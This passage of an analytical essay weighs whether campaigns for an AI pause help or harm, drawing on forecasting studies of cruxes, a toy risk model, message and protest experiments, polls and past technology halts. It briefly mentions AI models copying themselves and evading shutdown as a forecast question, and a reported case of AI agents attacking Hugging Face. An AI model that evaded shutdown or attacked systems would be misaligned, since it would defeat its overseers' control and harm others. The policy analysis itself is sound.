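The chance that at least one person goes ahead with a harmful initiative is about 50 per cent for four people and 82 per cent for ten. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence first. If they can't, each could ask what the initiative would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful, because one person's decision matters only in that case. In one version of the model, the only person able to act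 should proceed on any positive estimate of the initiative's value, while each of four people should proceed only if their estimate is at least 1.

People can act alone on AI in many ways. Anyone with enough money can start an AI company, and any group can launch a pause campaign that affects how politicians see everyone else who worries about AI. The people who take these steps are the ones who judged them most favourably, so their confidence is weaker evidence than it seems. No one can enact a pause alone, because a law needs a majority.

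The curse also works in reverse when any one party can block an initiative. The party with the most pessimistic estimate then decides the outcome, so good initiatives fail too often. An international pause that needs every major AI power to join could be blocked this way. Even if everyone involved had the same aims, the curse would therefore produce too many campaigns and too few treaties.

People disagree about how much weight to give it. The model assumes that people err independently, but AI safety advocates read the same arguments and may all make the same mistake, in which case deferring to the majority would not help. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Many reforms began with a few people who ignored general opinion. The model gives a campaigner better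 reason to find out why other informed people declined to run the same campaign than to drop the campaign because they declined.

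## How to find the questions that decide the sign

A campaigner who asks informed people why they declined to run the same campaign will hear many reasons, most of which will not settle whether campaigning lowers the risk. The useful reasons point to a crux, a question whose answer would change someone's view of whether a strategy helps. How much people disagree about a question does not show whether it is a crux.

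Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found examples of both in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical how likely various events were by 2030, and how each event would change their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median worried participant put the chance that the American government would require tests of AI systems before deployment at 80 per cent, while the median sceptic put it at 10 per cent. Yet learning the answer would not have changed the median estimate of catastrophe in either group.

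By contrast, both groups saw a 5 per cent chance that researchers would find a solution to alignment that most people who had thought carefully about it expected to work. Such a solution would have cut the worried group's median estimate from 25 per cent to 2 per cent but left the sceptics' estimate unchanged, so it was a crux only for the worried group.

A question that affects how dangerous someone thinks AI is may not help them decide whether a campaign would do good or harm. Someone who learned that the risk was 30 per cent rather than 10 might want a pause more, but still not know whether campaigning would lead to a good pause or a bad one.

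### Writing each view as a chain of causes

One way to find cruxes is to write out each view as a chain of causes and see where the chains differ. Stein-Perlman describes two starting points. Threat modelling starts with a disaster and traces what would have to happen first, which shows where someone could intervene. A theory of victory starts with a good future and works back to the conditions that would bring it about. Those conditions become intermediate goals, such as a treaty to prevent risky AI development.

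In the pause supporters' theory of victory, campaigners increase public demand for a halt, voters press politicians, governments negotiate a worldwide pause, and alignment researchers use the time. Leicht's threat model begins the same way but ends in a domestic halt, so it differs from the supporters' theory on which kind of pause would be enacted. Belrose disagrees with the supporters one step later, about the effects of a pause, because she expects even a worldwide one to do harm. Evidence that treaties are easier to get than they look might persuade Leicht, but it would not persuade Belrose.

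Another check, from *conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, is to put your own probabilities into the structure of an opponent's model. If a supporter of campaigning does this with Leicht's chain and still concludes that campaigning helps, the two disagree about probabilities. If the supporter now reaches Leicht's conclusion, they disagreed because the supporter's own chain left out a step.

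The chains can branch almost without end. *The Crux List* collects questions that might change someone's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from losing control of AI, from whether greater intelligence confers much power to whether people would shut down the internet to stop an escaped AI. It finds "no compact central disagreement" among them, only many disagreements that affect each other. The list for a campaign should be shorter, because the campaign's effect depends on differences in risk between outcomes. For example, the difficulty of building good robots may greatly affect how dangerous AI is, but if it changes the risk by the same amount with or without a pause, it can be left out of the calculation.

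### Strategic perspectives and scenarios

Some researchers start with whole strategies and ask what each one assumes. Matthijs Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* sorts these assumptions into technical ones (such as how hard alignment is), ones about deployment (such as who will build advanced AI first), and ones about governance (such as when laws are likely to work). He regards disagreements about them as the cruxes behind different plans of action.

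Maas uses the term "strategic perspective" for a set of views that tend to go together: assumptions about the problem, an idea of what success would look like, favourite historical analogies and near-term goals. If he is right that they go together, changing someone's mind about one assumption may not change the strategy they prefer, because their other views still support it. Maas also points out that people who want AI to go well may not need to agree on a single plan, as long as they avoid wrecking each other's plans. People can use a classification like this to notice assumptions they have missed, but not to work out which of them matter most.

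Comparing strategies across scenarios goes a step further. Researchers have done this for three strategies:

- cooperative development, in which several developers and governments work on safety and defensive technology together;
- strategic advantage, in which one project tries to get decisively ahead of the others;
- a global moratorium.

They varied the difficulty of alignment and the time left before AI transforms society. Cooperation did best when alignment was easy and there was plenty of time, but they ruled it out if only a few years remained, because the temptation to race would be too strong. On fairly short timelines, strategic advantage looked better as alignment became harder. If alignment required fundamentally new methods, or was impossible, only a moratorium would be enough, unless the world had more than about 20 years to prepare.

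The researchers ranked the strategies by judgement, assuming that all three are feasible and that nobody has a prior reason to prefer one. They considered a moratorium the hardest of the three to enact. Their comparison therefore helps in judging the ideal policy but is of little use in judging a campaign for it. It does suggest that the difficulty of alignment is a crux, as Manheim found in the 2023 debate.

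### When opponents look for cruxes together

People tend to describe their opponents' reasoning badly, so another method, which scientists call adversarial collaboration, has the opponents work together. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes the usual form, in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests. Nobody can run a decisive test of whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, so Rosenberg and colleagues asked opponents to look for early signs that would change their minds.

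The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read, argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each had to summarise the other's views. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast, and chose a few for closer study.

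Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question by how much, on average, its answer would change a participant's belief. In one of their examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35 per cent. If AI does this, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28 per cent, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 15.7 per cent. The question is a fairly good crux because both answers are plausible and either would change her estimate. An event that would terrify her but that she considers almost impossible gets a low score, and Rosenberg and colleagues call it a red flag.

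The two sides hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of catastrophe rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the reaction of governments and the public to AI, not to anything they had heard from the sceptics.

One of the best shared cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1 per cent, but the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1 per cent chance. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether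 superforecasters like themselves would change their minds, and the most informative for the concerned group was whether alignment researchers like themselves would. A campaigner cannot investigate these questions, although they show whom each group trusts.

Each group could summarise the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. The groups differed partly because they expected change at different times. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups saw similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI, at 40 per cent for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. They also trusted different kinds of evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and doubted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group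 gave more weight to such arguments and to the fact that many species died out after humans arrived.

So little movement is disappointing, but it doesn't mean the method is useless. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in such projects said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they hadn't and 41 per cent said it was complicated. The AI study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so the exact rankings of most of its questions could be due to chance. The participants also made their forecasts just after the release of GPT-4 and may think differently now.

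One question was whether governments would enforce an international halt to AI capabilities research for at least six months by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 9 per cent if they did and about 22 per cent if they did not. This difference may be weaker support for a halt than it seems, because most participants were probably estimating what else would be true of a world that had one. Governments able to agree on a halt might also handle AI more carefully in other ways. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that such answers cannot show whether the event itself helps or harms.

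### Better questions from interviews

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to generate better questions. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) began by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that probability and were at least 10 per cent likely. They could also build a branching tree by naming later events that mattered only if an earlier one had happened.

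The interviews yielded 75 questions precise enough to forecast. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

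The best new question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and the response would be ineffective. It provided 6.3 per cent of the information that the superforecasters would get from learning whether extinction would happen, compared with 0.28 per cent for the best popular question. Another good question was whether AI systems would take away people's basic rights by 2030, for example by preventing at least 5 per cent of a country's adults from voting in a national election. The interviews produced a larger share of questions about alignment and actual harm than the websites, which concentrated more on how fast AI was advancing.

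The comparison is limited because all eight judges were relatively sceptical superforecasters, and the experts' answers suggested that experts valued somewhat different questions. The process was also laborious. But the comparison shows that popularity is a poor guide to what would change people's minds. Similar interviews about pause campaigns would have to start with a different question, such as how much a particular campaign would raise or lower the risk. Interviewees would then name events or findings that would change their estimate.

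### A campaign in numbers

A small model can show which uncertainties could change the sign. All its numbers are invented. Suppose a campaign raises the chance of an effective treaty by 1 percentage point, the chance of a unilateral pause by 3 points, and the chance of a backlash, in which politicians become hostile to any AI safety law, by 5 points. Compared with no new policy and no backlash, the treaty cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10 points, the unilateral pause adds 3 and the backlash adds 1. The campaign's effect on the risk is then

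(0.01 × −10) + (0.03 × 3) + (0.05 × 1) = −0.10 + 0.09 + 0.05 = +0.04 points

The campaign slightly raises the risk, even though its intended outcome would cut the risk by far more than either of the other outcomes would add. The next step is to change one number at a time and see when the sign flips.

| Quantity | Value in the example | The campaign lowers the risk if the value is |
|---|---|---|
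| Added chance of a treaty | 1 point | above 1.4 |
| Risk removed by a treaty | 10 points | above 14 |
| Added chance of a unilateral pause | 3 points | below about 1.7 |
| Risk added by a unilateral pause | 3 points | below about 1.7 |
| Added chance of a backlash | 5 points | below 1 |
| Risk added by a backlash | 1 point | below 0.2 |

A quantity is a crux if it could plausibly differ enough from its value in the example to change whether the campaign raises or lowers risk. Suppose people disagree about whether the treaty would remove 8 points of risk or 12. The campaign adds risk either way, by 0.06 or 0.02 points, so the disagreement does not affect the decision. But if nobody knows whether the campaign adds 1 point or 2 to the chance of a treaty, that is a crux, because at 2 points the campaign lowers risk by 0.06 points.

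Changing one number at a time can miss combinations that flip the sign. A treaty that removed 12 points would not flip it alone, nor would a unilateral pause that added only 2, but both together would, because the total becomes −0.12 + 0.06 + 0.05 = −0.01. The forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues collected have a similar gap, since participants considered only one event at a time.

### What an answer is worth

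Rosenberg and colleagues used "value of information" to mean an expected change in belief. For someone choosing a strategy, the more useful meaning is how much answering the question first is expected to improve the outcome of the decision. The two can differ widely. An answer that doubled a campaigner's estimate of the risk would change their beliefs a lot, but it wouldn't improve the decision if they would go ahead either way.

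Suppose that a unilateral pause is equally likely to add 3 points of risk or to remove 1, and that the other numbers stay the same. If it adds 3, the campaign raises the risk by 0.04 points, as before. If it removes 1, the effect of the campaign is −0.10 − 0.03 + 0.05 = −0.08. A campaigner who does not know which is true can expect

(0.5 × 0.04) + (0.5 × −0.08) = −0.02 points

This is better than the zero effect of not campaigning, so the campaigner should go ahead. But a campaigner who finds out first can campaign only if the pause removes risk and stay at home if it adds risk:

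(0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × −0.08) = −0.04 points

Finding out first doubles the expected reduction in risk from 0.02 to 0.04 points, so the information is worth 0.02 points. If the two possibilities had been that a unilateral pause adds 2 or 3 points of risk, the campaign would have done harm either way, and finding out which was true would have been worth nothing.

Research is rarely certain. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, whichever answer is right. If it finds that a unilateral pause adds risk, the campaign's expected effect is (0.8 × 0.04) + (0.2 × −0.08), or +0.016, so the campaigner should stop. If it finds that the pause removes risk, the expected effect is (0.2 × 0.04) + (0.8 × −0.08), or −0.056, so the campaigner should continue. Averaging −0.056 with zero for stopping gives −0.028, which makes the study worth 0.008 points, less than half as much as a certain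 answer. A study that was right two thirds of the time or less would be worth nothing, because even if it found that the pause adds risk, the campaign would look no worse than doing nothing.

Waiting can also weaken the campaign. If the campaigner waits until the answer is certain and the campaign then has only half the effect it would have had, the expected result goes from −0.04 back to −0.02, and the campaigner gains nothing by finding out. Supporters of an early pause, who think that public opinion and treaties take years to change, therefore have a reason to do their research while campaigning.

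All this assumes that the two possibilities are equally likely, and we may not know that. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes mainly from ignorance, not randomness. In its example, you know that one side of a die has a star and that three others might. The chance of rolling a star is then at least 1 in 6 and could be as high as 4 in 6. Likewise, a campaigner may know only that the effect of a unilateral pause is somewhere between removing 1 point of risk and adding 3, which puts the campaign's effect between −0.08 and +0.04. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate exactly what an answer is worth, but the range still shows that the question is a crux, because its two ends call for different decisions.

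### The cruxes between the views

The disagreements about a pause come down largely to four questions:

- Does campaigning increase or reduce support for measures that would lower the risk?
- How closely will the enacted version match what the campaigners asked for?
- Does a pause that binds only some developers raise or lower the risk?
- How much worse or better would human takeover be than AI takeover?

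The first question is empirical, and Elmore is more hopeful about the answer than Leicht. In the model, the answer affects the chance of every outcome, especially the 5 points of backlash.

The second question is also empirical, and it is the main point on which Leicht and his critic disagree. Its answer sets the ratio of unilateral pauses to treaties, which is three to one here. A campaign that doubled all three of its effects would double the harm, from 0.04 to 0.08 points, whereas one that won fewer unilateral pauses and more treaties could turn the harm into a benefit. Campaigners have some control over this ratio because they can choose what to ask for and which bills to oppose.

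The third question has a factual answer, but it is harder to find because nobody can observe the same world both with and without a partial pause. Researchers have to study parts of the question instead, such as how much development would move abroad and how much researchers could learn about alignment from existing models. The answer also depends on how hard alignment is.

The fourth depends both on what an AI or a dictator would do with power, which is a factual question, and on how to compare the results, which is a question of value. *The Crux List* gives other examples, such as whether giving up advanced AI for good would itself be a catastrophe. When somebody posted 20 possible futures on Twitter and asked which were catastrophic, people disagreed strongly about most of them. *The Crux List* suggests giving each future a numerical value instead of classing it as a catastrophe or not,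 which would at least show how far apart people are.

The earlier arithmetic comparing the two takeovers can also show whether this disagreement affects the decision to campaign. In the case where a unilateral pause removes 1 point of risk, the campaign's effect on risk is −0.08. Suppose the treaty's 10-point reduction is entirely in the risk of AI takeover, and enforcing the treaty adds 3 points of human takeover risk that the model left out. If the two takeovers are equally bad, the treaty's net benefit falls to 7 points and the campaign's effect becomes −0.05. The campaign would do harm only if human takeover were more than about 2.7 times as bad as AI takeover.

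## Whether messages and protests gain or lose support

The first of these four questions is the easiest to study by experiment. Researchers can show a message about AI to randomly chosen people and compare their answers with those of people who saw something else. Most of these experiments measure how worried people are or what they say they would do, and few include questions about a pause. These outcomes can change independently, as attitudes and arrests did in the Californian Scared Straight trial.

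### Whether fear of extinction distracts or persuades

Critics often complain that warnings of extinction distract people from the harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, a pause campaign could weaken support for other AI laws. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this complaint with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions, about either extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits. Others read no headlines.

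The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, the largest, people who had read about extinction rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. People remained more worried about present harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they read.

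So the complaint looks weak as a claim about public opinion. Extinction stories might still take newspaper space or legislators' time away from other harms, and a survey experiment can't measure that.

An Oxford master's student, with funding from Lightspeed Grants, asked 1,200 Americans directly about a pause. The student wrote three articles about catastrophic risk from AI, one frightening, one hopeful and one that moved from fear to hope, and randomly assigned each participant to read one or none. The frightening article raised the share of people who gave existential risk the highest rating from 2 per cent to 9 per cent. It also raised support for a six-month pause the most.

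By contrast, all three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant differences between them. The hopeful article may have made up for being less frightening by convincing readers that regulation would work. Readers who felt more hopeful tended to support a pause less, so a message that suits a campaign for a regulator may not suit a campaign for a pause. But the student tested only one article for each mood, so other differences between the articles could explain the results. The student also admits to testing too many things without firm hypotheses.

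### What people say would make them act

A campaign needs people to act as well as agree. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. It tested three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. In each of 15 questions, participants chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Jobs ranked first and children second. Extinction ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

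The method ranks the six themes against each other, so it doesn't show how many of them, if any, would persuade people. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health scored poorly mainly because of one message about an AI therapist.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety. They want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about extinction would do badly. But marketing specialists stand to benefit from a finding that the movement needs new messages.

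A British trial in March 2026 avoided some of these problems. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. Extinction again came last, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. Jobs scored 58, so the American result for jobs may not hold everywhere. The index compares the harms with each other, so a score of 14 does not mean extinction moved a seventh as many people as environmental harm did.

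Social Change Lab also has an interest in the subject. In its Manifund funding appeal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promises evidence that AI safety campaigners can use and says that "virtually no empirical research exists" on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

Concrete stories may help with any theme. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Stories about individual victims raised concern about AI more than stories that relied on statistics did.

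These results give pause campaigners a reason to talk about harms other than extinction, but people who join because of those harms may want a different law. A petition against a proposed data centre in Pennsylvania collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The largest protest by PauseAI, an international campaign group, drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. The people who signed the petition wanted to keep a building out of their town, and nothing suggests they would insist on a treaty. Leicht fears that such grievances will determine what the movement asks for. If they do, the message that mobilises the most people could increase the chance of a domestic halt more than the chance of a worldwide one.

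### What a politician's statement does

Leicht and Elmore both worry that campaigning could make AI safety a partisan issue. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) examined why AI had not yet divided voters. Their discussion paper, which has not been peer reviewed, reports an experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The researchers are academics, and the Italian province of Bolzano funded the work.

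Participants read either nothing or one of three statements by a fictitious politician about automation, AI and jobs. The politician promised growth and new jobs in the first, warned of job losses and promised to protect workers in the second, and mentioned both possibilities in the third. Among people who read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

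The statements did not make people more willing to act. Among those who read no statement, 45 per cent said they would sign one of three petitions. The optimistic statement reduced that by 3 points and the balanced one by 3.5. The pessimistic statement, the one most like a campaigner's, had no significant effect, so Battiston and colleagues' conclusion that politicising AI reduces mobilisation does not apply to it. People also tended to move away from what they had believed before, which narrowed disagreement. A party had little to gain from using AI to mobilise its own voters.

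Some survey answers in the study were also a poor guide to what people did. About 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent went on to sign one on Change.org. The gap isn't always so wide, since more than a quarter of participants in the British trial signed a real petition. The study's researchers questioned 2,991 of its participants again about two months later and found no remaining difference in policy views between the groups. A campaign can repeat its message, unlike an experiment with one statement, but its organisers shouldn't expect a single article or speech to change opinion for long.

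### Conservatives, liberals and a real incident

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, offers more recent but weaker evidence. In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial as they listen to a message to show how they feel about each part. Engagious held two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It published no scores and did not disclose how many people took part or who paid for the tests.

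In the first round, the script argued that people should fear a catastrophe because the heads of AI companies had warned of one. This argument convinced many liberals but few conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants were horrified.

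The story may well have been the reason, but Engagious changed other things too. The second script acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. Different people in the room could also explain the different reaction. To isolate the effect of the story, Engagious would have had to randomly assign people to scripts that differed only in the story.

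Conservatives and liberals, whether or not they feared a catastrophe, supported six measures, including government testing, a switch to turn AI off in a crisis and stronger export controls on chips. A pause was not among the six. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", which fits Elmore's view that a precise demand is better than a vague one. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them favoured a binding international agreement. This is slight evidence that some voters can distinguish a unilateral measure from an international one, and the size of the group is unknown.

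### What a before-and-after survey cannot show

Nearly all the research on protest is about causes other than AI risk, especially climate change. It measures whether people like the protesters, care about the cause, and support the policy the protesters want, and these can change in different directions. It also measures support for more moderate groups in the same movement, which is where a radical flank effect would appear.

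In 2022, Social Change Lab surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil, a group known for blocking roads. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 per cent, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). Another set of figures for the same surveys shows a rise from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. Support grew more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. Neither Social Change Lab nor Climate Emergency Fund is a neutral observer of protest. The lab's founder worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion, and the fund is one of the lab's funders.

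A before-and-after survey shows that opinion changed, but not why. A heatwave or a climate summit in the same weeks could have raised support for every environmental group even without the road blocks. Answering the first survey may also lead people to think about the climate and answer differently the second time. The link with awareness is weak evidence that the protests contributed, because opinion changed more among people who had heard about them. But awareness was not randomly assigned, and people who follow environmental news closely would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and other events that could have changed their opinion.

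The link with awareness had a p-value of 0.004, so a link at least that strong would be very unlikely to appear by chance if there were none in the population. A common cause, such as an interest in the news, could still explain it.

Some research on AI messages also lacks a comparison group. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* reports a study in which every participant, in the United States or the Netherlands, received the same message about existential risk and answered questions before and after it. Any rise in concern could come from the message or from people guessing what the researchers hoped to hear. A comparison group that read something equally alarming on another subject would not stop people from guessing, but it would show how much of the rise was specific to AI.

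Older historical evidence is no better on this point. According to Waging Nonviolence (2022), the sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" and found the effect in donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. But a group may turn to radical tactics because the moderates are already winning most of the attention and support, and records like these would then make it look as though the radicals caused the moderates' success.

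### Experiments on radical tactics

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by using invented groups. In two online experiments with a total of 2,772 people, participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was the same for everyone. The first group used either peaceful marches or radical tactics. The radical tactics included blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks with blood in the animal rights experiment, and damaging fossil fuel companies' property in the climate change experiment.

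The group that used radical tactics lost much of its support. In the animal rights experiment, its average score fell from 3.94 to 2.99, while the moderate group's rose from 5.01 to 5.25. In the climate experiment, which used a longer scale, support for the moderate group rose from 69.3 to 73.2. Both gains are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from those who had read about radical tactics and another from the rest, the first would like the moderate group more about 54 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Support for climate policies did not change.

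Simpson and colleagues point out that their design may favour a positive effect, because participants read about the two groups in quick succession and could easily contrast them. With more time between the two, people might remember only that animal rights activists throw blood. The experiments also compared the effect of a radical group with that of a second peaceful group, so they don't show whether the moderates would do better with a radical flank than with no other group at all.

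Later studies disagree about whether extreme protests reduce support for a movement's cause and policies. In Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), a researcher named Nylund describes two studies, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded a property and spray-painted it. The extreme tactics could turn people against the activists, but Nylund and his colleagues found no evidence that they reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports that extreme protests reduced support for climate policies such as a carbon tax, and that more extreme protests reduced it further. It found that extreme protests did not benefit a moderate group.

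| Study | Support for the radical protesters | Support for a moderate group | Support for the cause or policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Fell | Rose slightly | No change found |
| Nylund and colleagues, in Anthropocene Magazine | Could fall | Not reported | No fall found |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Fell | No rise found | Fell |

In all the experiments, extreme tactics made the people who used them less popular. None found that such tactics increased support for a policy, and one found that they reduced it. Advocates therefore have little evidence that damaging property would help them win a law. Most of these experiments used peaceful protest as the standard of comparison, so they did not measure what it achieves.

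None of these studies tested a protest about AI, and their results may not apply well to one. Most people already had a view on climate change before protesters began blocking roads. Many people may first hear of an AI pause from protesters, so their opinion of the protesters could affect their opinion of the policy much more than it would for climate change.

### Whether moderates must share the radicals' goal

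Leicht doubts that AI safety could benefit from a radical flank, arguing that radicals help moderates only when the two want the same thing. A frightened politician can then satisfy the movement by dealing with the moderates. If protesters want a halt and policy experts want transparency rules, the protesters may make the experts look like part of an extreme campaign.

The experiments by Simpson and colleagues allow a partial test, because they varied the first group's aims as well as its tactics. In the animal rights experiment, the moderates campaigned against cruelty on farms. Half the participants read about a first group with similar aims, and the rest read about one that wanted to end all use of animals. Radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.42 points when the two groups' aims were similar and by 0.05 points when they were far apart. In the climate experiment, the gains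 were 5.1 points when the aims were similar and 2.6 points when they were far apart.

Both experiments therefore lean toward Leicht's view, but the difference between the two gains was not statistically significant in either (p = 0.064 and p = 0.37), so it may be chance. The results don't show that a shared goal is necessary, though it may help. The experiments also measured ordinary people's opinion of a group, whereas Leicht is concerned with how politicians and opponents would treat it. Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink, and possibly become a loss, if opponents persuade the public that the radicals and the moderates are one group. That supports Leicht's other worry, about advocates and protesters who share funders.

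A different result counts more against Elmore's hope that demanding a pause will make licensing look moderate. In both experiments, the first group's radical tactics significantly changed support for the moderates, but its radical aims did not. Campaigners for a pause mostly combine radical aims with peaceful tactics, so these results give little reason to expect them to help moderates. On 28 February 2026, a coalition marched past the London offices of several AI companies to demand binding citizens' assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). A peaceful march like this is unlikely to produce the effect that Simpson and colleagues measured. Elmore could answer that her claim is about how a policy looks beside a more drastic one, while Simpson and colleagues measured support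 for groups. An experiment that presented licensing either alone or next to a pause would test her claim more directly.

### Whether AI is dividing the parties

American voters still seem to agree more about AI than about most contested issues. In a Gallup poll in October 2025, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. In May 2026, Gallup found that seven in ten opposed data centres near their communities. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that discontent with AI companies was surging in both parties. In Britain, *UK Compass*, which surveyed 2,774 adults, found that views on AI were broadly consistent across demographic groups.

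A national average can hide a divide between the parties, but high overall support limits how large that divide can be. Suppose half of Americans lean towards one party and half towards the other. If 80 per cent of everyone wants safety rules, at least 60 per cent of each half must want them, because the other half can supply at most 50 of the 80 points. Overall support of 70 per cent guarantees only 40 per cent in each half. If 67 per cent of people think AI is advancing too quickly, as in the polls that 80,000 Hours cites, the figure in one party could be as low as 34 per cent. So the polls are good evidence that safety rules have support in both parties, and much weaker evidence that slowing AI down does. None of the poll questions was about a halt.

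Agreement is also easier to keep while few people care. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a June 2025 survey in five countries, in which people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. The subject has since become more prominent, with President Trump and Senator Sanders on opposite sides. Battiston and colleagues found that political ideology made no significant difference to how people reacted to their statements, but they attributed those statements to a fictitious politician. If voters adopt the positions of leaders they already support, the same statements could divide them when made by Trump or Sanders.

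## Whether campaigns produce the policy they ask for

A campaign affects AI risk mainly through what governments enact, whatever it does to public opinion. Campaigners have won halts to other technologies, but governments usually gave them something narrower than they had asked for, and some halts lasted much longer than anyone had planned.

### Halts to earlier technologies

| Technology | What campaigners asked for | What they got | What it left out | How long it lasted |
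|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | A voluntary halt to certain experiments until scientists had assessed the risks | The halt | Other genetic research | July 1974 to February 1975, then safety rules |
| Gain-of-function research (altering viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous) | A halt to experiments that might create pandemic viruses, until someone had assessed the risks | A stop to new American funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Private and foreign research, and several projects that officials later exempted | October 2014 to December 2017 |
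| Nuclear tests | An end to all tests | A 1963 treaty against tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests, and countries that did not sign | Still in force |
| CFCs (chemicals that damage the ozone layer) | Bans and consumer boycotts | An American ban on most aerosols in the late 1970s, then a treaty in 1987 | At first, most other uses | Still in force, with stricter rules |
| Genetically modified crops in Europe | A ban | A refusal to approve new crops, then strict rules on approval and labelling | Crops approved earlier, including imported animal feed | About five years for the refusal; strict rules remain |
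| Nuclear power in Germany | Closure of every plant | A three-month halt at the oldest plants in 2011, then a law closing them all | Newer plants, some of which ran for 12 more years | The last plants closed in April 2023 |

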